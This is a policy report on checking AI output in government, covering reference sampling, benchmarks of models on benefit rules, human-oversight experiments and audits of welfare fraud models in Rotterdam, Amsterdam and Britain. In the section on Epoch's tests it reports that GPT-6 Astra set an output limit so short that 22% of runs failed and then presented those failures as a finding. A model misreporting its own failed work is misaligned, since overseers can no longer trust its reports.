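A busy official may open a few references and assume the rest are similar. In an illustrative case, a report has 150 references, of which nine (6%) are fabricated. The official picks ten at random and would recognise any fabricated one among them.

The first one she picks is real with probability 141/150. If it is, the second is real with probability 140/149, and so on. The chance that all ten are real is

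(141/150) × (140/149) × … × (132/141) ≈ 0.53.

She is therefore slightly more likely than not to find nothing wrong. The result depends on the assumed rate:

| Assumed fabrication rate | Fabricated references | Chance that a check of 10 finds none | Chance that a check of all 150 finds none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3 | 81% | 0% |
| 6% | 9 | 53% | 0% |
| 12% | 18 | 27% | 0% |

At the 6% rate, she would have to open 42 references to have less than a 5% chance of finding no fabricated ones. If she found one, she would know only that the report had a problem, and would still have to find the other fabricated references. Opening all 150 would take twelve and a half hours at five minutes each, which would cost little compared with a fee of several hundred thousand dollars.

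A full check is less reliable than the table suggests, because reviewers make mistakes. If a reviewer overlooks one in ten of the fabricated references she opens, there is a 61% chance that she will miss at least one of the nine. She would still almost certainly catch several, which is enough to send the report back.

Disclosure would make a small check far more effective. Suppose the supplier tells her which 30 references a chatbot completed, and all nine fabricated ones are among them. If she picks her ten from those 30, the chance of finding no fabricated references falls from 53% to about 1%.

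### Summaries of interviews and policy reports

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, tested a tool that uses a language model to summarise asylum interview transcripts for the officials who decide the claims. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. The model is based on GPT-4, according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reported that technical specialists read every AI-generated summary before decision-makers saw it, and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. Officials who used the remaining summaries spent 23 minutes less on each transcript than a comparison group. Sampled decisions were of similar quality in both groups, and the Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected decision quality.

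That conclusion covers only summaries that had passed a specialist's check. It doesn't show what would have happened if officials had received the other 9%, or what will happen if nobody screens the summaries in daily use. The summaries also did not show where in the transcript each point came from, so officials could not easily check a doubtful one. In the survey, 23% of respondents were not fully confident in the information.

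Policy reports proved harder in a test by RAND, an American research organisation. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Abilities to Process and Understand Technical Policy Reports*, Abdurahaman, Puri and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems whether claims were faithful to the reports they were based on. The systems had to choose among six categories that separated, for example, a partly inaccurate claim from an unsupported one. They chose correctly 48% to 54% of the time. This task is harder than judging claims true or false, and guessing would be right about one time in six. RAND's published summary does not name the systems and describes them as baseline versions, so a specially adapted tool might do better. Even so, a buyer should not rely on an untested model to confirm that a consultant's sources support the text.

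### Benefit rules and eligibility

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the model-testing company Vals AI, tested 13 models on 230 questions that people might ask while applying for or receiving SNAP, the main food benefit in the United States. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 71.7% when it could search the web and ask follow-up questions, and 63.4% when it could do neither. GPT-5.5 scored 57.2% with both aids, and the lowest score was 44.3%.

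The models did badly on questions about overpayments, fraud and refused applications, where a wrong answer could do the most harm. Each topic had only a handful of questions, so those scores are rough. The models struggled more clearly with procedures that differed between local offices, often because the relevant manuals were not public. An agency that gave a model its own manuals might get better answers. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because it considers performance saturated, so the June scores may understate what current models can do.

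Models can do much better when they are given the full rule and the facts. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on two requirements for British citizenship, knowledge of English and knowledge of life in the UK. The most advanced models applied both rules correctly every time, but GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, scored 48.8% on the English requirement. A supplier who says only that it used "GPT-5" therefore leaves out which version it used, which is important for judging reliability.

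Both requirements are short and have few exceptions. A full citizenship decision involves longer chains of exceptions, which the study did not test for Britain. Penalty rules have such chains too. The study compared the models with its own rule-based program, so its authors had an interest in finding the models' weak points.

The leading models of mid-2025 were unreliable at long calculations. *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on simplified American tax returns, with all the necessary information supplied, and fewer than a third of the returns were correct. The models misread tax tables, made arithmetic errors and misjudged eligibility. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the study is better evidence of the kinds of error they make than of their current error rate.

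### Current models doing analysts' work

In November 2026, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* described how Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had tested six newer models, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's best, on work that its own staff do, such as planning research and analysing data. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports on an earlier round in which the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the grading criteria on average. Their work would still have been sent back for revision, and a model may reach such a score by meeting the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a length limit too short for the models it was studying to finish their answers, and 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these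 failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

A department could easily miss this kind of error. If a code-analysis tool could not process a fifth of a benefits system and its output described the rules in that part as faulty, the claim would look like any other finding. Only someone who looked at the tool's runs would know that it had not processed those rules.

Epoch graded the models on its own tasks and by its own taste, which another employer might not share. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares models, found a similar gap on 91 tasks that required sorting through thousands of untidy files and producing a finished document. Claude Fable 5 had the highest overall score but met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Models do succeed at narrower jobs. Epoch now partly automates simple charts because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one on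 the first try.

### From an error rate to somebody's payment

None of these tests measures how well AI works out what an existing system's code does, which is the job of Deloitte's approved tool. The Beeck Center's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes experiments that do the reverse, turning SNAP and Medicaid rules into summaries and code, and calls understanding of how to do this well "still early". A buyer also cannot assume that a high score on a well-defined exercise carries over to a complicated system. Brand and Burnham (2026) make this point about tests of office work in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, since the test tasks are clearer and more self-contained than real jobs.

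An error rate also gives every mistake equal weight, but the harm depends on what the mistake affects. Nobody lost money when GPT-4o put a question about a refuge under the wrong heading. If a model misread two rules out of 200, its error rate would be 1% whether the rules set the layout of a letter or cancelled payments. To measure harm, researchers would have to trace how the model's mistakes affected decisions and compare those decisions with the ones that should have been made. The Home Office came closest to doing this, but it had removed the faulty summaries beforehand.

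A department can measure how accurately a tool reads the department's rules by having a lawyer and a programmer check a random sample of, say, 60 rules. If the tool had misread 5% of the rules, there would be a less than 5% chance that a sample of that size contained no mistakes, so finding none would be good evidence that the error rate was lower. In a system with 1,000 rules, a lower rate could still leave dozens misread, so the lawyer and programmer should also check every rule that can stop a payment.

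## Whether human reviewers catch AI errors

That check works only if the lawyer and the programmer notice when a rule has been misread. Rules on government AI that rely on human review similarly depend on officials noticing errors. Experiments can test whether people do, because the experimenters know which outputs are wrong and can count how many people notice.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, collected 41 policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed officials' discretion to depart from its advice, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argued that all of them assume people can tell good algorithmic advice from bad, an ability that most studies have failed to find. People accept wrong recommendations and override right ones. Judges in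 several American jurisdictions, for instance, often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates.

Staff struggle to catch an algorithm's mistakes partly because the agency usually adopted it for predicting better than they do. Green also thought that weak oversight does harm, because it reassures the public about a faulty tool and leaves a junior official to take the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man on a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief all blamed the investigators. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works, and to win public approval, before it uses an algorithm.

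Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check in advance, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again. His conclusion applies less firmly to facts a reviewer can look up, such as whether a book exists or what a section of an Act says. He also called it an open question how far better design could improve oversight. In Monash University's *AI blind spot* (2026), a researcher who studies AI in schools complained that people assume human oversight works instead of testing it.

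### Approving a recommendation about one person

The experiment closest to the work of a benefits office is in *LLMs in social services*, by Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026). They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles that help people apply for food benefits. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the rules. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers had written the suggestions into the test in advance, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy anywhere from 53% to 100%.

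The control group got 49% of the questions right. Caseworkers with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, averaged 27 percentage points more, and those with the worst averaged 8 points more. But on 35 questions for which some caseworkers had received a wrong suggestion, the control group scored 38%, a correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 35 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 18. Wrong suggestions did the most damage on easy questions, which most caseworkers would have got right by themselves, cutting accuracy by about two-thirds.

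An agency that measured only the average would miss this. If a chatbot is right on 90% of such questions, and the two effects stay the same, the average change is

0.9 × 35 − 0.1 × 18 ≈ +30 points.

The agency would report a large improvement, while the clients who asked the other tenth of the questions would get worse advice than they would without the chatbot. On the same assumption, even a chatbot that was right only 35% of the time would raise the average. Better average decisions are a good reason to use a tool, but they don't show that staff catch its errors.

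The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also rejected correct suggestions, so even with a chatbot that was always right, they answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly. Gosciak and colleagues had asked them not to consult outside tools, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with the policy manual open. These caseworkers also advise applicants rather than decide claims, and government eligibility staff have more training in this one programme.

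Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether reviewers correct a biased system, and report the results in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Most of them work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In 2023, they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. One group had no AI. A second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" model that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on its model might lead them to discriminate, and showed both groups with AI how their model weighed each characteristic.

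The warning made no measurable difference, since participants followed the two models equally. Without a model, they had somewhat favoured women. With the fair model they favoured neither gender, and with the generic one they favoured men. Yet even when one applicant had a clearly better grade, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although following the model would have earned most of them more money. A high override rate is therefore poor evidence of good oversight, because a reviewer can disagree with a system often and still absorb its bias. In interviews afterwards, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own idea of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override.

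Reviewers may also follow advice selectively, accepting a recommendation more readily when it fits a stereotype. This is called selective adherence. Dutch experimenters gave participants a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Participants trusted an algorithm no more than a human expert, so there was no sign of automation bias. But they were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped minority. A later study with civil servants, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern. The scandal may have made officials more cautious, and nobody knows how long such caution lasts.

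### Call workers who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of human review comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether a report of neglect or abuse needs an investigation. From August 2016 they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. For a time, a technical fault fed wrong data into some of the scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the score on the worker's screen with the one the model should have produced.

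Workers did not simply follow the displayed scores. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those with wrongly low scores for investigation, against about 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right. Social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group, but for only 15% of the others in that range.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. The software marked the cases it scored as highest risk for mandatory investigation unless a supervisor agreed otherwise. Workers investigated 66% of all marked cases. They investigated a smaller share of the cases marked by mistake, as they should have, but still visited 57% of those families.

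Workers could detect this fault because they had access to the missing facts. They heard the call themselves and could open the records that the score was supposed to use. A model that misjudged correct data would have been harder to catch. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not vary the conditions because they studied past decisions, but their study had an advantage over the laboratory studies because it examined experienced staff deciding about real children.

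The findings from the hotline and the Los Angeles experiment can be reconciled because the workers were in different situations. The call workers had evidence independent of the score and had done the job before the score existed. The caseworkers had only a question, a suggestion and their own memory, and without help they were wrong half the time. Australian officers who heard job seekers' explanations before imposing a penalty were in a situation much more like the call workers'.

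### Checking a long report

None of these findings transfers directly to an official reviewing a consultant's 200-page report. She faces thousands of statements, most of them true, rather than a single recommendation to accept or refuse. The closest evidence comes from academic peer review.

Peer reviewers can miss crude errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) documents 100 fabricated citations in papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Two named the author as "Firstname Lastname". As with the false references in Deloitte's review, this count excludes any that reviewers caught. Reviewers probably missed these because they weren't looking for them. In a small survey in *GhostCite* (2026), 76.7% of 30 reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 80% had never suspected a fake one. This explanation is more hopeful than inability, because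 a buyer can instruct a reviewer to check references.

Software can help reviewers look for errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran them through several AI systems. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but together they found 93, though Litvak did not count false alarms. All seven missed errors were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An official who uses such a tool on a report about penalty rules should therefore bring her own list of what the report ought to cover, or nobody may notice that a batch of rules is missing.

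False alarms are a serious cost in Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*. They tested AI systems on 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with planted citation errors. GPT-5, working as an agent that could search for sources, found 84.4% of the errors. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that were right, was only 55.0%. If both figures come from the same counts, the second share, p, follows from

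0.55 = 2 × 0.844 × p ÷ (0.844 + p), so p ≈ 0.41.

About six in ten flags would then be false alarms. Newer models have probably improved on this, but some of the difficulty was access, because many legal sources require a commercial subscription.

Relying only on an audit's automated flags can lead to false accusations. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects an earlier audit that reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. Spaces were lost when the audit software read the references from PDF files, which made real identifiers look invented. Before a department seeks a refund from a consultant, a person needs to confirm each flag.

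### Reviewing a sample of outputs

When AI has classified thousands of letters or read thousands of rules, staff can check only some of the results. How they choose those results matters a good deal. Yorke's confidence threshold, for example, flagged anywhere from almost none to two-fifths of the answers. A random sample does not depend on the model's confidence.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a citation check at AAAI-26, another AI conference, which used AI to write reviews. The organisers picked 100 of these reviews at random and ran their 1,356 citations through a detection tool, which marked eight as unsure and two as fake. Staff looked up all ten and found that nine were real. This is a good way to deal with false alarms, but the organisers describe no manual check of the 1,346 citations that the tool passed, so we know only that at least one citation was fabricated.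 Checking a few dozen of the passed citations by hand would also have tested whether the tool missed fabrications.

People who review batches also get things wrong. In *Bias in the Loop*, 2,784 participants compared figures that an AI had extracted from companies' emissions reports with the original tables, and accepted or flagged each one. An official checking a sample of extracted case facts would be doing a very similar task. *AI Output Quality Governance*, a business briefing by Sneider (2026), reports that participants with a favourable view of AI accepted more of the wrong figures, and that paying participants for accuracy did not help. These findings are second-hand, so they deserve less weight than the study's design.

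A trial in Colorado's unemployment insurance office shows how to keep reviewers' opinions of AI from affecting their judgments. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) had eight adjudicators draft follow-up questions for claimants and employers on 200 old claims, sometimes with a language model's help and sometimes without. Six quality reviewers then compared the drafts in pairs without knowing whether the model had helped with them.

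All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, but blind reviewers found no overall difference in quality between drafts written with and without it. The average time saved was four seconds, which could easily be chance. The trial had only eight volunteers and measured draft quality, not whether adjudicators caught errors. Even so, its results are a reason not to accept a staff survey as assurance. Two adjudicators who said the tool often gave them new topics produced better drafts with it, so an average can hide a real benefit for some staff.

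### Which conditions help

Giving reviewers access to the original evidence has the best support from real decisions, because the call workers could compare the score with the records. However, no one has cleanly tested whether this access helps. Gosciak and colleagues are now studying whether quotations from the policy rules make caseworkers more accurate.

Green cites experimental studies in which people used algorithmic advice better when they made a preliminary decision before seeing it. Reviewing this way takes longer because reviewers do the work themselves before checking the AI's answer, so an agency might reserve it for decisions that could stop a payment.

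Time also matters, since earlier research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that time pressure and complex tasks made people rely more on a machine. In the Colorado trial, quality reviewers compared adjudicators' unaided drafts with the questions the office had originally sent. They preferred the drafts in 56% of comparisons and the originals in 26%. The trial had no backlog, which may explain the difference, but the participants may also have been better than average or taken more care because researchers were watching.

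According to Green, training people to distrust automation reduces automation bias but cannot eliminate it, and the bias persists even when people are explicitly told to verify. Reviewers also need skill at the underlying task, because someone who cannot answer a question alone can hardly correct a wrong answer to it. Seniority is a poor measure of that skill. Experience was only weakly linked to accuracy among the Los Angeles caseworkers, and the Illinois CPA Society (2026) described an experiment in which experienced auditors discounted good specialist advice because it relied heavily on AI.

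Reviewers need authority to refuse, since they can change nothing without it, but the American judges had that authority and often used it badly. Explanations have a worse record. In some experiments Green cites, they increased people's trust in a recommendation even when it was wrong, and in others, seeing a model's workings made people less able to spot its errors. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that holding people accountable for their decisions reduces automation bias.

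### Requirements an auditor could verify

An agency could test its reviewers by planting known errors among the outputs they see, as the experimenters did. This would give auditors something to measure, which the phrase "meaningful human review" does not. The agency should use closed cases, as Colorado did, so that no claimant is harmed if a reviewer misses an error.

If a reviewer catches all 20 errors planted to test her, her real miss rate is probably below 14%, because a reviewer who missed 14% of errors would have only about a 5% chance of a perfect score (0.86²⁰). With five planted errors, that chance would be 47%, so a perfect score would be weak evidence. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a nonexistent section number may still miss an exception that the AI misread.

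The share of planted errors that reviewers catch can also be used to estimate how many real errors an ordinary sample contains. If reviewers catch 70% of planted errors and find seven real ones in a sample of 100 outputs, the sample probably contains about ten.

| Task | Term for a directive or contract | What an auditor would examine |
|---|---|---|
| One person's case | The reviewer enters a provisional decision before the system shows the AI's recommendation | Times of both entries, and how often reviewers changed their minds |
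| One person's case | The reviewer can open the original records and refuse the recommendation | Access logs, and a second opinion on samples of both refusals and acceptances |
| One person's case | Reviewers pass a test on similar cases without AI help | Test papers, scores and pass mark |
| Long report | Named people check specified sources, calculations and code, and compare the contents with the buyer's own list | Signed record of each check, repeated on a random selection |
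| Long report | A person confirms every error that software flags, and also checks some items it passed | Both sets of results |
| Sample of outputs | The buyer draws the sample at random, and reviewers do not know which items AI produced | Selection method and full results, including exclusions |
| All three | Reviewers face planted errors before launch and at set intervals, with a stated minimum detection rate | The errors, the share caught and what the agency did after a poor result |
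| All three | The agency sets a maximum workload per reviewer | Items per day and time spent on each |

Time records can show that no review took place if the time is very short, but they cannot show that a review was good. Someone can leave a file open over lunch, and even time spent working doesn't guarantee that errors are caught. The caseworkers in Los Angeles spent about the same time on each question with the chatbot (37 seconds) as without it (38 seconds), and still followed wrong suggestions.

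The agency should repeat the planted-error test because habits change after launch. Caseworkers' use of the Los Angeles chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. Staff elsewhere may gradually start approving everything. The Allegheny call workers had learned to read a case file before they saw a score, but an agency that hires people after automation has to teach them that skill deliberately. If reviewers keep missing serious errors after training, a second reviewer's signature from someone in the same position will not help much, and the agency has to improve the tool or stop using it for those decisions.

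## What audits of deployed welfare algorithms found

Outsiders depend on what an agency releases to learn how a live system treats people, but journalists, auditors and campaigners have examined several systems that select benefit claimants for checks. These systems are machine-learning models that score people, not language models, and an official decides what happens after the model flags someone.

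### Rotterdam's fraud-risk model

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam scored its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients for fraud risk, using a model the consulting firm Accenture had helped build. Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers in an average year. Some only had to produce documents. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes. Some people lost part or all of their benefit over small mistakes.

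Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the project, made more than 100 freedom of information requests across a dozen countries (Lighthouse Reports, 2023). Of the dozens of cities its reporters contacted, only Rotterdam released its trained model. The city also released the code and a list of the model's 315 inputs, but refused on privacy grounds to share the training data and sent charts instead. It had accidentally left the data, without names, in the file containing the charts.

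Because the reporters had the model, they could use it to score hypothetical people. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and a woman in the other, and compared the scores. The women were 1.25 times as likely as the men to be placed in the high-risk group. The same method showed that people with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be placed there as people with good Dutch. Age had the largest effect, with the youngest people scoring highest. Some profiles combined several such traits. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be rated high-risk as the opposite profile, a single Dutch man.

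Deleting a sensitive input would not necessarily have helped. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the reporters edited the data to give everyone one child and changed nothing else, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the effect came from other characteristics that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

The training data explains some of the results. It came from past investigations, some of which followed anonymous tips or campaigns against particular groups, such as young men in one neighbourhood. It included only 52 people under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have included about 880. The model therefore had data on very few young people, even though age was its most important input.

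The model was also not very accurate. Rotterdam's own evaluation found it 50% better than picking people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule. At 1.5 times that rate, about 32% of the people the model flagged would have broken a rule, and roughly two-thirds would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who reviewed the results, called it "essentially random guessing".

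Braun and colleagues could show whom the model rated as suspicious, but they did not know which people in the data had broken the rules, so they could not show whether it was wrong about young people or migrants more often than about others. According to an article republished by the Pulitzer Center, Rotterdam paused the model in 2021 after criticism from outside auditors, two years before the reporters published their findings. The auditors had found that recipients could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. The city said its own tests had also found bias, which it could not remove even after changing the inputs four times.

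### Why a fairly accurate model can flag mostly innocent people

A fraud model that most people would call accurate can still flag more honest applications than fraudulent ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit and 3% of the applications are fraudulent. A model that flags 90% of fraudulent applications and 10% of honest ones would flag 270 of the 300 fraudulent applications and 970 of the 9,700 honest ones, so 78% of the applications it flagged would be honest.

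| | 3% of applications fraudulent | 21% of applications fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent applications flagged | 270 of 300 | 1,890 of 2,100 |
| Honest applications flagged | 970 of 9,700 | 790 of 7,900 |
| Share of flagged applicants who are honest | 78% | 29% |

Both columns use the same model and differ only in the amount of fraud. An agency therefore needs to know how common fraud is to work out what an accuracy figure means for the people flagged, and published statistics may not include that rate. For example, the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) puts fraud at 6.8% of spending on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The share of claimants who commit fraud could be quite different.

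### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019, hoping to avoid another childcare benefits scandal. The model would replace the caseworker who decides which welfare applications need investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications and find problems in a larger share of those it investigated.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describe the safeguards for Smart Check, the city's welfare fraud algorithm. Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets people see how each input affects the score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, but not gender, nationality or age. The city consulted its data protection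 officer, a municipal privacy commission and Deloitte, and all three approved.

The Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates who advise the city, criticized the project, which led the city to drop some inputs, including age. In March 2022 the council argued that an algorithm was "disproportionate" when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. It asked the city to abandon the project, but the city went ahead.

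It then tested the model on about a year's worth of real applications. Investigators checked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants show how much depends on the definition of fairness:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants the model wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
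| Applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures but Dutch applicants worse on the last, where a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure, reasoning that wrongful investigations are a burden every group should bear equally.

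The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which agencies rarely do. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

### How correcting one bias can create another

To correct the model, Amsterdam gave more weight in training to past cases where a Western applicant had merited investigation or a non-Western applicant had not, and less weight to the others. Nationality was not an input, so the change worked through inputs correlated with it. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants at almost the same rate.

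Such a correction worsens the other measures. For 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, the figures in the table mean that the model flags 346 Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly, and 530 non-Dutch applicants, 177 of them wrongly. To equalise the number of wrongful flags, the city has to remove 40 from the non-Dutch group. Since it can't tell which flags are wrong, it will lose some correct ones as well. If it loses 50, the model will flag 440 non-Dutch applicants, 137 of them wrongly.

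Both groups now have 137 wrongful flags. But the share of flags that are wrong has fallen from 33% to 31% for non-Dutch applicants and is still 40% for Dutch applicants, so the gap on that measure has grown. In addition, 50 applications with real problems go unexamined. No imperfect model can equalise all these measures when the groups differ in how often their applications have problems. The city's figures imply that about 47% of Dutch applications in the test had problems, compared with 60% of non-Dutch ones.

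The correction can also affect groups it was not aimed at. An input correlated with nationality may also be correlated with other characteristics, so changing its influence can change other people's scores. In Amsterdam, the gap between parents and other applicants widened after the reweighting, an effect the city had not checked for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned that a model could be fair to migrants overall and still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postcodes.

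### What happened in the live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model, this time with real consequences. The model flagged more people for investigation than caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding applications with problems. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants.

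The extra investigations probably occurred because more than half of the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold for a flag was too low, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain.

Some of the 22% gap between women and men may have been chance. If half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of everyone, it would have wrongly flagged about 132 women and 108 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. If it wrongly flagged 30%, chance would be a poor explanation. Either way, a pilot of this size can reveal a large bias but can't rule out a moderate one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate, and wanted another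 year of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

### Did the safeguards work?

One can read Amsterdam's pilot as a success for assurance. Before it began, the city stated in a public register that it would decide afterwards whether the new method was better for residents. It measured the results, found that the method was not better and stopped the pilot within months, whereas Rotterdam used its model for about four years.

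Most of the safeguards, including the explainable design, the bias test, the privacy reviews and Deloitte's advice, suggested that the model was ready. Only the live results showed that it wasn't, and by then applicants had been investigated because of it. Benefit recipients had opposed the model from the start, and they needed no data science to point out how rare fraud was.

De Zwart and some of the recipients go further and conclude that governments should not use such models on welfare applicants at all. De Zwart objects to judging people by patterns in other people's past behaviour, however well the model performs. One failed pilot can't settle whether that objection is right. It also can't show that every such model would fail, since this one had at least one fault that was easy to fix.

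Anyone arguing against trying these algorithms also has to consider the alternative. When Amsterdam dropped Smart Check, it went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on the caseworkers' bias but has postponed it several times.

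On balance, Amsterdam's experience is good evidence for testing a model on live cases, with a real willingness to stop, rather than relying on approvals given beforehand. The city could have limited the harm by running the model on new applications alongside caseworkers, without letting its output affect anyone, until the results were clear. De Zwart suggested using the same technology instead to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. A mistake there would waste some of an official's time rather than put an innocent person under investigation.

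### Britain's model for benefit advances

People who need money before their first Universal Credit payment can ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for an advance. Since May 2022 a machine-learning model has scored these requests for risk. The riskiest go to an employee, who decides whether to pay. DWP doesn't tell the employee the score, or that a model made the referral, and it mixes these referrals with requests from a control group. This is a sensible defence against automation bias, since the employee has no recommendation to follow.

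For some time, outsiders knew little about whom the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) fraud detection model flagged. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had used freedom of information law to obtain an internal analysis showing disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that DWP "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems, says committee*. The committee's members asked to see the latest results "in confidence if necessary", The Stack's *Don’t worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reported.

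DWP's fuller analysis, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (July 2025), compares how often the model referred each group and how often those referrals were correct. A value of 1 means the group's rate is the same as the comparison group's.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
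| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Reported an illness | Reported none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but referrals of the older group were much less likely to be correct. It referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, with about the same accuracy. Non-UK nationals were therefore also more than twice as likely to be referred by mistake, so the model would fail by the measure Amsterdam chose.

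DWP saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept using the model, but promised to retrain it. It defends this partly by arguing that a mistaken referral does little harm. People who got their advance after a referral typically waited one day longer. This delay is far milder than a home visit, but a day can matter to someone asking for an advance because they have no money. The National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* added that the over-referred groups were more likely to have to find extra evidence.

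The analysis has larger gaps than its tables suggest. DWP counts a referral as correct if an employee refused the advance, even if the employee wrongly refused an honest person. It measured only one characteristic protected by equality law, age, because too few of the people referred had answered its questions about the others. The figures therefore don't show how the model treats disabled people or ethnic minorities.

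DWP also says the model is 2.9 times as good at finding fraud as a random sample, which it describes as half high-risk and half low-risk requests. Even if none of the low-risk requests were fraudulent, the fraud rate among high-risk requests would be only twice that of the whole sample, so DWP must have adjusted the figures in a way it does not explain.

The savings are modest. In a letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP's most senior official put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). He also acknowledged that DWP has no programme of random checks to measure how many requests are fraudulent. Without one, it is hard to say how much fraud the model misses.

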